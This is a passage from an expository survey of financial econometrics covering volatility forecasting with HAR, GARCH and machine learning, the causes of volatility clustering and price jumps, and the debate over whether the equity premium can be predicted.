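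For example, a forecast could put weights of 0.35 on the last day's realised variance, 0.35 on the weekly average and 0.25 on the monthly average, and add a constant of 0.05. Suppose realised variance is 1 every day for a long period, jumps to 4 for one day and then returns to 1. The forecast rises from 1 to 2.29 after the jump and falls to 1.24 after one calm day. After five calm days, the jump leaves the weekly average and the forecast is 1.03. The forecast returns to 1 only after 22 calm days, when the jump leaves the monthly average too.

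### Does machine learning do better?

HAR has become the standard benchmark for newer methods. Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, compared it with a range of newer methods on the shares of 29 large American companies from the Dow Jones index. They used five-minute prices from January 2001 to December 2017 and kept the last 847 trading days for testing. The table gives each model's mean squared error as a percentage of the basic HAR model's, averaged over the 29 shares. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The "extra predictors" are nine variables, including implied volatility, earnings announcements, trading volume and measures of the economy.

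| Model | Next day, past variance only | Next day, extra predictors | Next month, past variance only | Next month, extra predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 100 | 96.6 | 100 | 129.0 |
| HAR on logarithms | 99.5 | 90.1 | 105.2 | 91.9 |
| Random forest | 102.0 | 90.1 | 101.9 | 60.4 |
| Best neural network | 95.4 | 88.5 | 90.4 | 78.6 |

When all the models used only past variance, the best neural network reduced the next-day error by less than 5 percent, and the random forest did slightly worse than HAR. Adding other predictors helped more, but a HAR model with the same predictors, fitted to logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme days, was as accurate as the random forest. Most of the next-day improvement therefore comes from the added predictors and from handling outliers well, and a forecaster can get much of it without machine learning.

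The monthly results favour machine learning much more strongly. With the extra predictors, the random forest's error was 40 percent lower than the basic HAR model's, while the ordinary HAR regression overfitted and became less accurate. Christensen and colleagues think the newer methods better capture how slowly volatility fades. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because 847 days contain only about 38 separate months, and shares in large companies tend to become volatile at the same time.

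A larger comparison was less favourable to new methods. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (Pollok, 2022) compared forecasts of next-day variance for all the companies in the S&P 500 from 1993 to 2019. One method was the lasso, a regression that shrinks most of its coefficients to zero. It had about 6,000 predictors to choose from. For the average company, HAR had the lowest error on all three of the study's direct error measures, and the lasso came second. HAR's R-squared was 47 percent, close to the figure Andersen and Bollerslev found for currencies. A simple average of several forecasts had a slightly higher R-squared, 49 percent, but did much worse on the error measures because its forecasts were too high.

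The ranking also depends on a few extreme days. When Pollok pooled the errors of all companies and days, a simple moving average of squared daily returns had a lower root-mean-squared error than HAR, but HAR had a lower average absolute error. The rankings differ because squaring makes one huge miss count as much as thousands of small ones.

Pollok's study was posted online in 2025 and Christensen and colleagues' in January 2026, but both date from 2022, and neither covers the market turmoil of 2020.

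### One model for hundreds of stocks

Most volatility models have separate parameters for each asset. In *On the universality of the volatility formation process*, Rosenbaum and Zhang (2022) instead trained a single neural network on 862 American stocks together. They used a small LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Its inputs were each stock's realised variance and returns over the last 22 days. They first divided each stock's volatility by its typical level, so the network had to learn how volatility rises and falls rather than which stocks are more volatile.

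The network was trained on data from 2010 to 2015 and tested on data from 2016 to 2020. Its forecasts had lower squared errors than those of HAR and other standard models fitted separately to each stock. This may be only because the network learned from 862 stocks instead of one, so further tests helped check whether the stocks share a mechanism. Networks trained on a single industry did no better in that industry than in others, and additional training on an individual stock did not improve that stock's forecasts. The network trained on American stocks also did at least as well on 503 European stocks as a network trained in Europe, and retraining every year did not improve the forecasts.

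Rosenbaum and Zhang then matched the network's accuracy with a formula whose parameters are the same for every stock. About 90 percent of the weight goes to a forecast from past volatilities, in which recent days count most and the influence of older days declines slowly. The rest goes to a forecast from recent price trends. This probably wouldn't work if each company's volatility followed its own rules. But much of the same news affected all the stocks, and American and European markets often become turbulent together, so a test on very different assets would be stronger evidence.

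If the mechanism is shared across stocks, data from established stocks should help with companies that have almost no price history. Teller, Pigorsch and Pigorsch (2025) tested this on ten newly listed companies in *Realized Volatility Forecasting for New Issues and Spin-Offs using Multi-Source Transfer Learning*. Their method searches the histories of older stocks for periods that resemble the new stock's recent volatility, and adds those periods to the training data. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of models trained on the new stock alone, and the added data helped even after a single day of trading. The forecasts were also more accurate than those of models trained on the complete histories of all the stocks, which suggests that some past periods are more informative than others even if the mechanism is shared.

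### What option prices add

Implied volatility, the volatility that would justify an option's current price, is also a forecast. Practitioners usually state it as an annual figure, which can be converted to a daily one by dividing by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, usually taken as 252. An implied volatility of 16 percent corresponds to moves of about 1 percent a day. The best-known measure is the VIX, which measures the volatility that S&P 500 options imply for the next 30 days.

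Implied volatility can include information that past prices lack. If a share has been calm for months but a court will rule on the company's patent next week, a GARCH or HAR forecast will be low. Option traders know the date of the ruling and will pay more for options that expire after it, which raises implied volatility.

Christensen and colleagues found that implied volatility was one of the three most important predictors of a share's variance, together with realised variance over the last day and week. The random forest and the neural network relied on it more than the linear models did. The results hardly changed when they used only the part of implied volatility that current realised variance could not explain, so implied volatility added information of its own. Its value in a simple regression is less clear, because one method for selecting the best combination of predictors kept it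 and another kept only the three HAR averages.

Implied volatility is usually too high to use directly as a forecast of realised volatility. In the same data it averaged 26.3 percent a year, against 20.7 percent for the daily realised measure. Part of the gap is there because implied volatility includes overnight price changes, which the realised measure leaves out, and part is a premium that option buyers pay for protection. This premium varies, so the gap is harder to correct for than a stable one would be.

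Pollok tested a strategy that each day bought straddles on the fifth of stocks with the highest volatility forecasts relative to implied volatility and sold straddles on the lowest fifth. Before costs, it earned an average of 1.4 percent a day with HAR forecasts and 2.1 percent with a model that added factors common to all stocks, even though that model's typical error was more than three times as large as the HAR model's. The strategy only has to rank the stocks correctly, so forecasts that are too high for every stock can still work.

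These profits are too large to accept as reported. The better strategy's daily Sharpe ratio of 0.80 annualizes to nearly 13, far higher than is plausible in a competitive market. Pollok assumed that trades happened midway between the bid and ask prices, and included options whose bid-ask spread was as much as half their price. Real trading costs could easily have wiped out the profits.

### When calm ends suddenly

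Models based on past volatility raise their forecasts only after prices have started to move. They can predict that turbulence will continue, but they usually miss its first day. Better average accuracy does not necessarily help much with predicting that day. On the most volatile tenth of days, machine learning reduced the error by only 7.4 percent in Christensen and colleagues' study. Rosenbaum and Zhang excluded February to June 2020 from their test because they judged that outside events had driven volatility in those months. That is reasonable in a study of how volatility responds to its own past, but it means their results are little evidence of how accurate forecasts are when a pandemic begins.

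Volatility forecasts sometimes give useful warning. On 23 March 2000, shortly before technology shares fell sharply, Engle's GARCH model forecast a volatility of 1.46 percent for his portfolio, compared with a ten-year average of 0.83 percent. Three weeks later the portfolio lost 6.7 percent in one day. The forecast was right that the market was unusually risky, but it did not predict when the large loss would come.

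In February 2018 there was much less warning. Share prices had been exceptionally calm in 2017, and in November the VIX had closed at 9.14, the lowest level in Christensen and colleagues' 17 years of data. Many investors had bought products that gained when volatility stayed low. One of the largest was XIV, an exchange-traded note from Credit Suisse. Each day it returned the opposite of the percentage change in a set of VIX futures, contracts whose value depends on the future level of the index. XIV had nearly tripled in value during 2017.

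On Friday 2 February the S&P 500 fell 2.1 percent, and on Monday it fell 4.1 percent. If a GARCH model with the weights used earlier had been forecasting volatility of 0.6 percent a day before Friday's fall, it would have raised its forecast for Monday to about 0.83 percent. Monday's fall was nearly five times that. Options prices implied higher volatility, with the VIX closing at 17.3 on Friday, equivalent to about 1.1 percent a day, but Monday's fall was still nearly four times as large.

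The VIX more than doubled on Monday, to 37.3. To keep their exposure constant, firms managing XIV and similar products had to buy VIX futures after the price had risen, and many did so at about the same time near the end of the day. Their buying pushed the price up further, which increased the losses they were trying to limit. XIV lost about 96 percent of its value in one day, and on Tuesday Credit Suisse announced that it would close the note.

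After Monday's fall, the same GARCH model would have forecast volatility of about 1.4 percent for Tuesday. The turbulence did continue, and the S&P 500 fell another 3.8 percent on Thursday, but by then XIV's investors had lost almost everything.

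## Why does volatility come in clusters?

GARCH and HAR forecasts work because large moves tend to follow large moves, but neither model explains why this happens. One explanation is that important news arrives in bursts and prices move in response. Another is that traders create the clusters of large moves by reacting to prices and to each other, as the firms behind XIV did when they all bought VIX futures on the same afternoon. The difference matters to forecasters because a pattern that comes from traders' behaviour may change when different people or programs do the trading.

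### News that arrives in bursts

In 1973 the economist Peter Clark proposed that a day's return is the sum of many small price changes, and that their number depends on how much information reaches the market that day. If N pieces of news arrive, and each independently moves the price by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s, then:

volatility of the day's return = s × √N

If s is 0.1 percent, a day with 25 pieces of news has a volatility of 0.5 percent and a day with 400 has a volatility of 2 percent. The news is as likely to be good as bad on both days, so the direction remains unpredictable.

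Stephen Ross argued in 1989 that prices must be exactly as volatile as the information behind them. Suppose an asset will make a single payment next year, and everyone knows the current best estimate of its size. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, the price must equal that estimate, because otherwise traders could profit from the gap. If the estimate rises by 3 percent, so does the price. The variance of returns therefore equals the variance of percentage changes in the estimate. Interest and a steady reward for risk add a predictable drift to the price, but no variance.

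Neither argument explains clusters unless busy news days tend to follow one another. If N were drawn independently each day, volatility would vary but would not persist. We can reasonably expect some persistence, since a war or a banking crisis generates further news for weeks. Cont describes a proposal by Andersen and Bollerslev that the total flow of information combines many streams that fade at different speeds. The total would then fade quickly at first and more slowly later, much as actual volatility does. For example, if half of a burst of news has a half-life of one day and the other half has a half-life of 20 days, the excess falls by 27 percent on the first day but by only about 3 percent a day after two weeks.

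There is some direct evidence that news helps to forecast volatility. *Does Unusual News Forecast Market Stress?* (Glasserman and Mamaysky, 2015) studied more than 360,000 articles about 50 large financial companies. When negative news was worded unusually, volatility tended to be higher for several months afterwards.

### Traders who switch strategies

The main strength of the trading explanation is that it can produce clustered volatility from news that doesn't cluster at all. In a well-known model that Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi published in 1999, an asset has a true value that changes each period by an independent, normally distributed amount. Some traders, called fundamentalists, know this value. They buy when the price is below it and sell when the price is above it. The others, called chartists, follow price trends and copy each other's mood. Optimistic chartists buy and pessimistic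 ones sell, so the imbalance between buying and selling is:

excess demand = (optimists − pessimists) × a + fundamentalists × b × (value − price)

Here a is the amount each chartist trades, and b measures how strongly fundamentalists respond to a gap between value and price. A market maker sets the price, raising it when excess demand is positive and lowering it when negative.

Traders can also change strategy. They judge trend following by its recent profits, and fundamental trading by the gap between price and value, which they would gain if the price returned to the value. While the price stays close to the value, neither strategy has much of an advantage, and the share of trend followers drifts up and down. If that share passes a threshold, a small price rise attracts enough buying to cause a larger one, and volatility jumps. But the larger moves carry the price away from the value, which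 makes fundamental trading more attractive, so traders switch back and the market calms down.

This cycle can also explain why some turbulent or calm periods last much longer than others. Cont reports that Giardina and Bouchaud found that the difference in past performance between the strategies behaves like a random walk, and that traders switch when it crosses zero. The gaps between crossings vary widely. For a simple random walk, a gap of more than 10,000 steps is only ten times rarer than a gap of more than 100. Occasional very long gaps keep the sizes of price moves correlated over long periods, which would not happen if traders switched at a constant rate.

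### Investors who ignore small news

Cont thought that models like this contain too many ingredients to show which one causes the clustering. With Ghoulmie and Nadal, he built a simpler model without trend followers or a true value. Every day, all N investors receive the same signal ε, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Investor i has a threshold θᵢ, buys one unit if ε is above θᵢ, sells one if ε is below −θᵢ, and otherwise does nothing. In the simplest version, the return is:

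r = (buyers − sellers) / (λ × N)

where λ measures how much trading the market can absorb. After each day, every investor has a small probability q of resetting their threshold to the size of that day's return.

Suppose there are 1,000 investors, λ is 10, q is 0.01 and a typical signal is 0.1 percent. One day the signal is +0.15 percent. The 100 investors with thresholds below that buy, and the price rises by 1 percent. About ten investors then raise their thresholds to 1 percent, far above any likely signal, and stop trading until they next reset. The other 990 keep their old thresholds, so the market will be almost as responsive to news tomorrow as it was today. Large moves therefore tend to follow large moves, but the direction of each move depends only on that day's signal. As more investors become inactive, moves get smaller. Investors who reset after small moves start trading again,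 so volatility doesn't die out.

In a simulation with these settings, annual volatility was about 20 percent for returns but only 1.6 percent for the signals. The clustering lasted about 1/q days, or 100 days.

Clustering in this model requires investors to react to past returns and to differ from one another. If q is zero, thresholds never change, and each day's return is independent of the last. If q is 1, all investors have the same threshold and trade together or not at all. With the numbers above, the market would then alternate between moves of 10 percent and days without trading. Bursts of volatility in the model fade at a constant rate when signals are small, so the model may not reproduce the slow fade in real data.

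### How many large moves have news behind them?

If prices only pass on news, large moves should coincide with important news. Cutler, Poterba and Summers tested this in *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1988). They chose 49 major events between 1941 and 1987, including the attack on Pearl Harbor and the assassination of President Kennedy. The S&P index moved by an average of 1.46 percent on those days, compared with 0.56 percent on all days. Major news clearly moves prices, but it is so rare that, by a rough calculation from their figures, those days account for less than 3 percent of the variance of daily returns over the period. They also found that economic news, such as surprises in inflation or dividends, could explain about a fifth of the variance of monthly returns, or around a third under looser assumptions.

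Cutler and colleagues then looked up the *New York Times*'s explanations for the 50 largest daily moves since 1946. Some were convincing, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack for a 6.6 percent fall in 1955. But for a 6.7 percent fall in September 1946, the newspaper reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices". They judged, without calculating a proportion, that the news cited on most of the 50 days was not particularly important.

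Later studies have calculated the share of jumps linked to news, and their results differ widely. *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) used trained readers to classify the reasons newspapers gave for each jump the next day. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (Songrun He, 2026) gave a language model the headlines from the 15 minutes of each market-wide jump and asked it for the likely cause, if any. *Jumps, News, and Subsequent Return Dynamics* (Xiao, Yin and Zhao, 2020) compared jumps in funds that track US stock indices with economic news.

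Three other studies compared sudden moves in individual shares with news about the companies: *Stock price jumps* (Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues, 2008), *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2021) and *Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024).

| Study | Moves examined | Share linked to news |
|---|---|---|
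| He | Market-wide 15-minute jumps of at least 0.5%, 1997–2020 | Over 95% |
| Baker and colleagues | 1,179 daily moves of at least 2.5% in the US market, 1900–2023 | 83% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Jumps within the day in US index funds | 43% |
| Aubrun and colleagues | 37,452 one-minute jumps in 301 US shares, 2015–2022 | 4.3% |
| Joulin and colleagues | 177,674 one-minute jumps in 163 US shares, 2005–2006 | At most 3.6%, if each news item caused one jump |
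| Marcaccioli and colleagues | 106,680 clusters of one-minute jumps in 300 US shares, 2015–2019 | 1.0% |

Much of the difference comes from what the studies counted. In the single-share studies, a jump was a one-minute move several times larger than usual for that share, and Joulin and colleagues' data had seven or eight of these a day. Those studies also left out the hours when the market is closed, which is when companies tend to publish important news. About 70 percent of the jumps in Songrun He's data happened overnight. Marcaccioli and colleagues also removed jumps that affected many shares at once, which general economic news is most likely to cause.

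The high figures probably overstate how much news explains. Readers and language models that already know the market has moved can usually find a headline to match. Even on ordinary days, 57 percent of the newspaper accounts that Baker and colleagues sampled gave a reason for the day's move. Songrun He's study attributed a third of its jumps to events in foreign markets, and a fall abroad may itself result from traders copying each other. But some of the links are hard to dismiss, since 68 percent of the jumps that the model attributed to economic news happened in the same 15 minutes as a scheduled major data release.

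The low figures have problems too. At 14:13 on 24 September 2019, 248 shares jumped within a minute when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump. Aubrun and colleagues point out that their company news labels miss events like this. Many of the recorded jumps may also be false. *Jumps in High-Frequency Data* estimates that up to 90 percent of the jumps first detected in Dow Jones shares between 2006 and 2008 were not real. *Fact or friction* (Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij, 2014) found that researchers often mistake a short burst of volatility for a jump. This makes the counts less reliable but gives little support to the news explanation, because a burst of volatility without news still has to be explained.

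News explains many of the largest market-wide moves, but probably only a minority of the sudden jumps in single shares during the day. *So Many Jumps, So Few News* found that most relevant news quickly causes a jump, but that the vast majority of jumps have no identifiable public news as their cause.

### Before and after a jump

News may not explain why volatility stays high after a large move, even if it started the move. If prices absorbed each piece of news at once, volatility should return to normal within minutes unless more news arrived. Marcaccioli and colleagues found that it takes much longer. Excess volatility faded in proportion to 1/t^0.68 after jumps with news and 1/t^0.40 after jumps without news, where t is the time since the jump. By these formulas, the excess an hour after a jump is still about 6 percent of its one-minute level if there was news and 19 percent if there was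 not.

Volatility also began to rise up to 75 minutes before jumps without news, whereas jumps with news came almost without warning. This suggests that many of the unexplained jumps grew out of earlier trading. Joulin and colleagues think a temporary shortage of orders causes them. When traders who post offers to buy and sell become nervous, they withdraw their offers, and then even a modest order can move the price a long way.

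Marcaccioli and colleagues compared their results with a Hawkes process, a model first developed for earthquakes, in which every event temporarily makes further events more likely:

rate of price moves at time t = outside rate + sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all earlier moves i

Here tᵢ is the time of an earlier move, and that move's influence φ shrinks in proportion to 1/(time elapsed)^(1+θ). If each move triggers almost one more on average, volatility should fade with an exponent of 1 − θ after an outside shock and 1 − 2θ after a burst the process generated itself. Setting θ to 0.3 gives 0.7 and 0.4, close to the measured 0.68 and 0.40.

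This is better evidence for the trading explanation than clustering alone, because one parameter accounts for two separate measurements, but it is not conclusive. The model predicts that volatility should build up before a jump without news in the same way that it fades afterwards, but the build-up was weaker. Joulin and colleagues had earlier estimated the two exponents at about 1 and 0.5, which no single value of θ can produce. About half of the jumps in Aubrun and colleagues' sample had the abrupt shape of an outside shock, although only 4.3 percent were close to company news. Aubrun and colleagues suggest that traders sometimes treat a jump in one share as news about others, but some of these jumps may have followed news that the labels missed.

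### Why so many models produce clustering

All these explanations work like the coin game with a changing stake. In Clark's model the stake depends on the number of news items, in Lux and Marchesi's on the share of chartists, and in Cont's on the thresholds of individual investors. Any stake that changes slowly will produce clustering. Clustering in real prices is therefore good evidence that something slow-moving affects the size of returns, but we can learn little from it about what that something is.

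Cont discusses several other models that produce clustering, including one in which opinions spread among traders like an infection. Many have enough adjustable parameters to match a few known patterns. The Santa Fe artificial stock market, in which trading strategies compete and evolve, has so many parameters that, according to Cont, nobody can tell whether one of its periods represents a day or a minute.

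Controlled simulations can help by adding one mechanism at a time. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (Hashimoto, 2025) used this approach to study another widespread pattern, the high frequency of extreme returns. It tested three proposed causes: very large investors, traders who follow price trends, and traders who copy each other's mood. It simulated all eight combinations and compared the results with data on real shares. Each mechanism made the extremes more realistic, and trend following had the largest effect. All three could therefore be at work in real markets, and a model with only one of them could still look successful.

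### What this means for forecasts

A forecaster can use past volatility without knowing what causes the clustering, as long as conditions stay the same. The cause matters when the traders change, since a change of traders would not affect clustering that came only from the news. In Cont's model, if investors go from resetting their thresholds every 100 days on average to every 10, clustering lasts about 10 days instead of 100, even if the news is the same. A GARCH or HAR model fitted to data from before the change would predict that turbulence lasts much longer than it does.

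Historical evidence suggests that clustering has persisted as markets changed. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues still found it in Dow shares after the shift to automated trading, and Rosenbaum and Zhang's forecasts did not improve with yearly retraining. These results fit the news explanation well, but they don't rule out the trading explanation, because the programs that replaced human traders may also follow trends and react to recent volatility.

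Knowing what caused a move can also improve a forecast. A standard GARCH model treats all 3 percent falls alike, but Baker and colleagues found that volatility was lower in the two weeks after jumps that newspapers attributed to monetary policy than after other jumps. The difference was about three-quarters of the normal variation in two-week volatility. Volatility was higher after jumps that journalists struggled to explain, but it had also been higher before them, so a model based on past volatility would already capture some of that difference.

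## Can the reward for bearing risk be forecast?

The equity premium is the extra average return on shares over safe government debt. Long records support the forecast that shares will beat safe debt over the next fifty years, although they leave the size of the premium uncertain. Economists have argued for some forty years about whether they can forecast changes in the premium from one year to the next, and most of the methods that once seemed to work have failed on later data.

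### How long it takes to measure an average

The average return over any period is partly luck. If returns in different years are independent, the typical error is:

standard error = annual volatility / √(number of years)

The table shows how slowly this shrinks for a market with a volatility of 18 percent and a measured premium of 6 percent a year.

| Years of data | Standard error (points) | Range within two standard errors |
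|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | −5.4% to 17.4% |
| 25 | 3.6 | −1.2% to 13.2% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.9% to 11.1% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.4% to 9.6% |
| 400 | 0.9 | 4.2% to 7.8% |

It takes 36 years of data for the average premium to stand two standard errors above zero, and about 1,300 years to estimate it to within one percentage point. In Campbell and Thompson's data, which go back to 1871, the average premium is more than four standard errors above zero, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole premium. Luck may explain some of it, since economists study the United States so closely partly because its market did well.

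Averages are even less useful for detecting a change in the premium. If the premium were 7 percent for fifty years and 4 percent for the next fifty, the expected gap between the two averages would be 3 points, which is smaller than its standard error of 3.6. Anyone who wants to know whether the premium is high now needs some other indicator.

### What high prices imply

The best-known indicator is the price of shares relative to their dividends. If a share costs 100 and pays a steady dividend of 4, a buyer earns 4 percent a year as long as the price doesn't change. A buyer who pays 50 earns 8 percent. The higher price makes sense only if dividends will grow faster, investors will accept a lower return, or the price will keep rising relative to dividends forever.

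John Campbell and Robert Shiller turned this into an approximate equation in 1988:

log(price / dividend) ≈ constant + sum over future years j of ρʲ⁻¹ × (dividend growth in year j − return in year j)

Here ρ is slightly below one, about 0.96 in annual data. The equation follows from the definition of a return, provided the ratio doesn't grow without limit, and requires no assumption about how investors behave. Since the ratio has varied a great deal, it must have helped to predict dividend growth, returns or both.

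John Cochrane used this in 2008 to defend the predictability of returns. He regressed the next year's return and the next year's dividend growth on the log of the dividend-price ratio, using American data from 1926 to 2004. The two slopes have to satisfy:

return slope ≈ 1 − ρφ + dividend-growth slope

where φ, about 0.94, measures how much of the ratio's deviation from normal survives for a year. If returns were unpredictable, the dividend-growth slope would have to be about −0.09, so that low prices foretold falling dividends. Cochrane found a slope of almost exactly zero. The return slope was about 0.10, which means that when prices are 10 percent lower relative to dividends, the forecast for next year's return is about one percentage point higher.

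The return slope is weak evidence by itself. When Cochrane simulated histories in which returns were unpredictable, about one in five produced a slope at least as large. But fewer than 2 percent produced a dividend-growth slope as high as the real one, so the stronger evidence is that dividends did not respond. One objection is that companies keep dividends smooth and often return money by buying back shares. Dividend growth could then look unpredictable even if investors had correctly foreseen changes in profits. Even if Cochrane is right, the ratio moves so slowly that it is more useful for forecasting returns over the next decade than over the next month.

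### Forecasts that fail on new data

*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), by Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch, tested whether an investor could have used such indicators at the time. Goyal and Welch examined dividend and earnings ratios, interest rates, share issuance and a measure based on consumption. Many had predicted returns well within the sample used to fit them, but none would have helped an investor out of sample.

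A regression can forecast worse than the historical average even when its predictor is genuine, because the forecaster has to estimate the slope. Each slope estimated from T months of data adds roughly 1/T of the variance of returns to the squared forecast error. A predictor with a true monthly R-squared of 0.4 percent therefore needs about 250 months, or 21 years, of data to match the historical average. If 15 predictors together explain the same 0.4 percent, they need more than 300 years. Cochrane argued for this reason that poor out-of-sample results do not prove returns unpredictable. An investor who had followed the forecasts would still have done worse than one who used the historical average.

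Campbell and Thompson replied by ruling out forecasts that make no economic sense. In a short sample, chance can make high dividend yields appear to predict low returns, or produce a forecast that shares will earn less than safe debt. Campbell and Thompson discarded slopes with the wrong sign and replaced negative premium forecasts with zero. Many regressions then beat the historical average by small amounts, such as the 0.43 percent a month for smoothed earnings. The restrictions are sensible, but economists' ideas about the right sign come partly from the same history used to test the forecasts.

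*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) tested 29 variables from later research alongside the original 17, with data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables no longer predicted returns even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out-of-sample. Another version of the study, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* (Welch, Goyal and Zafirov), gives results for each variable with data to 2020. The table shows some of those results.

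| Predictor | Data | In-sample R² (%) | Out-of-sample R² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | Monthly | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Treasury bill rate | Monthly | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Amount of short selling | Monthly | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Consumption relative to wealth | Quarterly | 0.17 | −11.57 |
| Business investment relative to capital | Quarterly | 3.90 | 2.26 |
| Accruals (profits not yet received in cash) | Annual | 12.82 | 16.68 |

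Only 16 of the 54 tests had a positive out-of-sample R-squared. The result for accruals is remarkable if real, but annual data provide few observations, and a few of the 54 tests should look good by luck.

Some relationships may also have been real but later changed. The slope on the dividend-price ratio fell from 0.54 in the first half of Welch and colleagues' sample to 0.14 in the second, and the slope on the consumption measure changed sign. In *Detecting Multiple Change Points in Linear Models with Heteroscedastic Errors*, Horváth, Rice and Zhao (2025) found statistical evidence of such breaks in regressions that predict S&P 500 returns, even after allowing for changing volatility. Forecasters need decades of data to estimate a weak relationship, and it may not last that long.

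Combining many weak signals makes overfitting worse. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, calculated how much of a strategy's in-sample Sharpe ratio remains on new data. In a simulation based on commodity futures, a strategy fitted to ten years of data kept only about 30 percent. The loss came purely from estimation error, because the simulated market never changed. In Goyal and colleagues' data, overfitting also increased with the number of signals and decreased with longer histories.

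### Twelve thousand predictors and twelve months of data

Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that forecasters do better with far more parameters than observations. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022), a set of slides on the same work, recommends the largest model one can compute.

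The main test starts with 15 standard predictors, including the dividend-price ratio, several interest rates and last month's return. The model creates a new predictor by multiplying each of these by a random number, adding the results and taking the sine of the total. It repeats this with fresh random numbers until it has 12,000 new predictors. Every month, a regression fits these predictors to the previous 12 monthly returns. With 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations, infinitely many solutions fit perfectly, and the method picks the one with the smallest coefficients. A penalty on large coefficients, called ridge shrinkage, can make them smaller still.

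The forecast then sets how much of the market to hold. Kelly and colleagues found that this strategy had an out-of-sample annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 from 1926 to 2020. Its alpha, the average return beyond what its exposure to the market explains, was 2.9 standard errors above zero. The strategy also cut its holdings to almost nothing before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. If one year of data were enough to learn this, most of what economists believe about how hard it is to forecast the reward for bearing risk would be wrong.

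Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that the model learns almost nothing from those 12 months. When a regression has more predictors than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the past returns it was fitted to, and the weights depend on how closely each past month's predictors resemble today's. With thousands of random sine waves, the resemblance is approximately:

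similarity = exp(−2 × distance²)

where distance is the gap between the two months' values of the original 15 predictors. A month at a distance of 0.5 has a similarity of 0.61, and a month at a distance of 1 has only 0.14.

Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most recent months are nearly always the most similar to the current one and get the most weight. The model therefore follows a momentum strategy, buying after the market has risen. When the predictors become volatile, the distances between months grow, the weights shrink and the model holds less of the market, which is why it tended to get out before recessions. It would trade this way even if doing so had never been profitable.

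Nagel imitated the model with a one-line rule:

forecast = (0.05 / average variance of the predictors) × (12 × latest return + 11 × the one before + … + 1 × the oldest) / 78

The rule's alpha had a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the large model in the same test. The large model's t-statistic fell to 0.9 after controlling for the rule's returns. In another test, he added artificial reversals to the returns, so that rises tended to precede falls. The model kept buying after rises and underperformed the market benchmark. Separately, he replaced the predictors with scrambled versions that kept their persistence and volatility but lost most of their information about returns, and the model did almost as well as it had with the originals. A model that had learned from its data should have responded to both changes.

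Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. The original regression has no intercept, the constant term that normally represents the average return. When they added one, the large model's forecasts closely followed a plain average of the past 12 months' returns.

| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
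|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Average of past 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 predictors, with intercept | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The large model in the table uses the shrinkage that Kelly and colleagues found best. They had reported that complexity nearly doubled the Sharpe ratio relative to holding the market, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Neither timing method produced a significant alpha after 1975. Guo and colleagues also tried using past data to set the shrinkage. In 48 percent of months, this resulted in the strongest shrinkage available, which reduces the forecast to the 12-month average.

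The 12-month average doesn't fully account for the original version without an intercept. After controlling for that average, this version's alpha had a t-statistic of about 1.9 over the whole period, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud object that Nagel devised his rule after seeing what the large model did, so nobody could have used it as a benchmark beforehand. This objection is fair for the comparison of returns, but it doesn't explain why the model kept buying after rises when the data had been altered to penalize doing so.

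Nagel describes three other critiques. Buncic found that the advantage of complexity disappears if one averages the forecasts from different sets of random numbers before scoring them. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. Cartea, Jin and Shi showed that errors in measuring the predictors limit the gains from complexity. Fallahgoul derived limits on learning which imply that 12 months is too short to learn complex relationships.

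Large models may still be useful for forecasting returns. Laguerre (2026) proves in *Is sophistication a panacea?* that models of this type can beat a forecast of zero if their coefficients are shrunk enough. Weaker signals require more shrinkage. Complex models also need long histories, which may be out of date, so Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, choose the model and the length of its data window together. For 17 American industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, their method achieved an out-of-sample R-squared of 4.9 percent and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the best fixed window.

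Both studies use a forecast of zero as the benchmark, which is easier to beat than the average return. At the Sharpe ratio in Campbell and Thompson's data, always forecasting the true average would give an R-squared of 1.2 percent against zero without any skill at timing. Capponi and colleagues' method also beat the best long-window method only narrowly in two of the three recessions they studied, by 12.5 to 11.7 percent in 2001 and 4.1 to 3.9 percent in 2008.

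### Reading the premium from option prices

Ian Martin proposed a forecast in 2017 that does not rely on past returns. In a standard approximation, an investor chooses the share of wealth to hold in stocks as follows:

share in stocks = expected premium / (γ × variance of returns)

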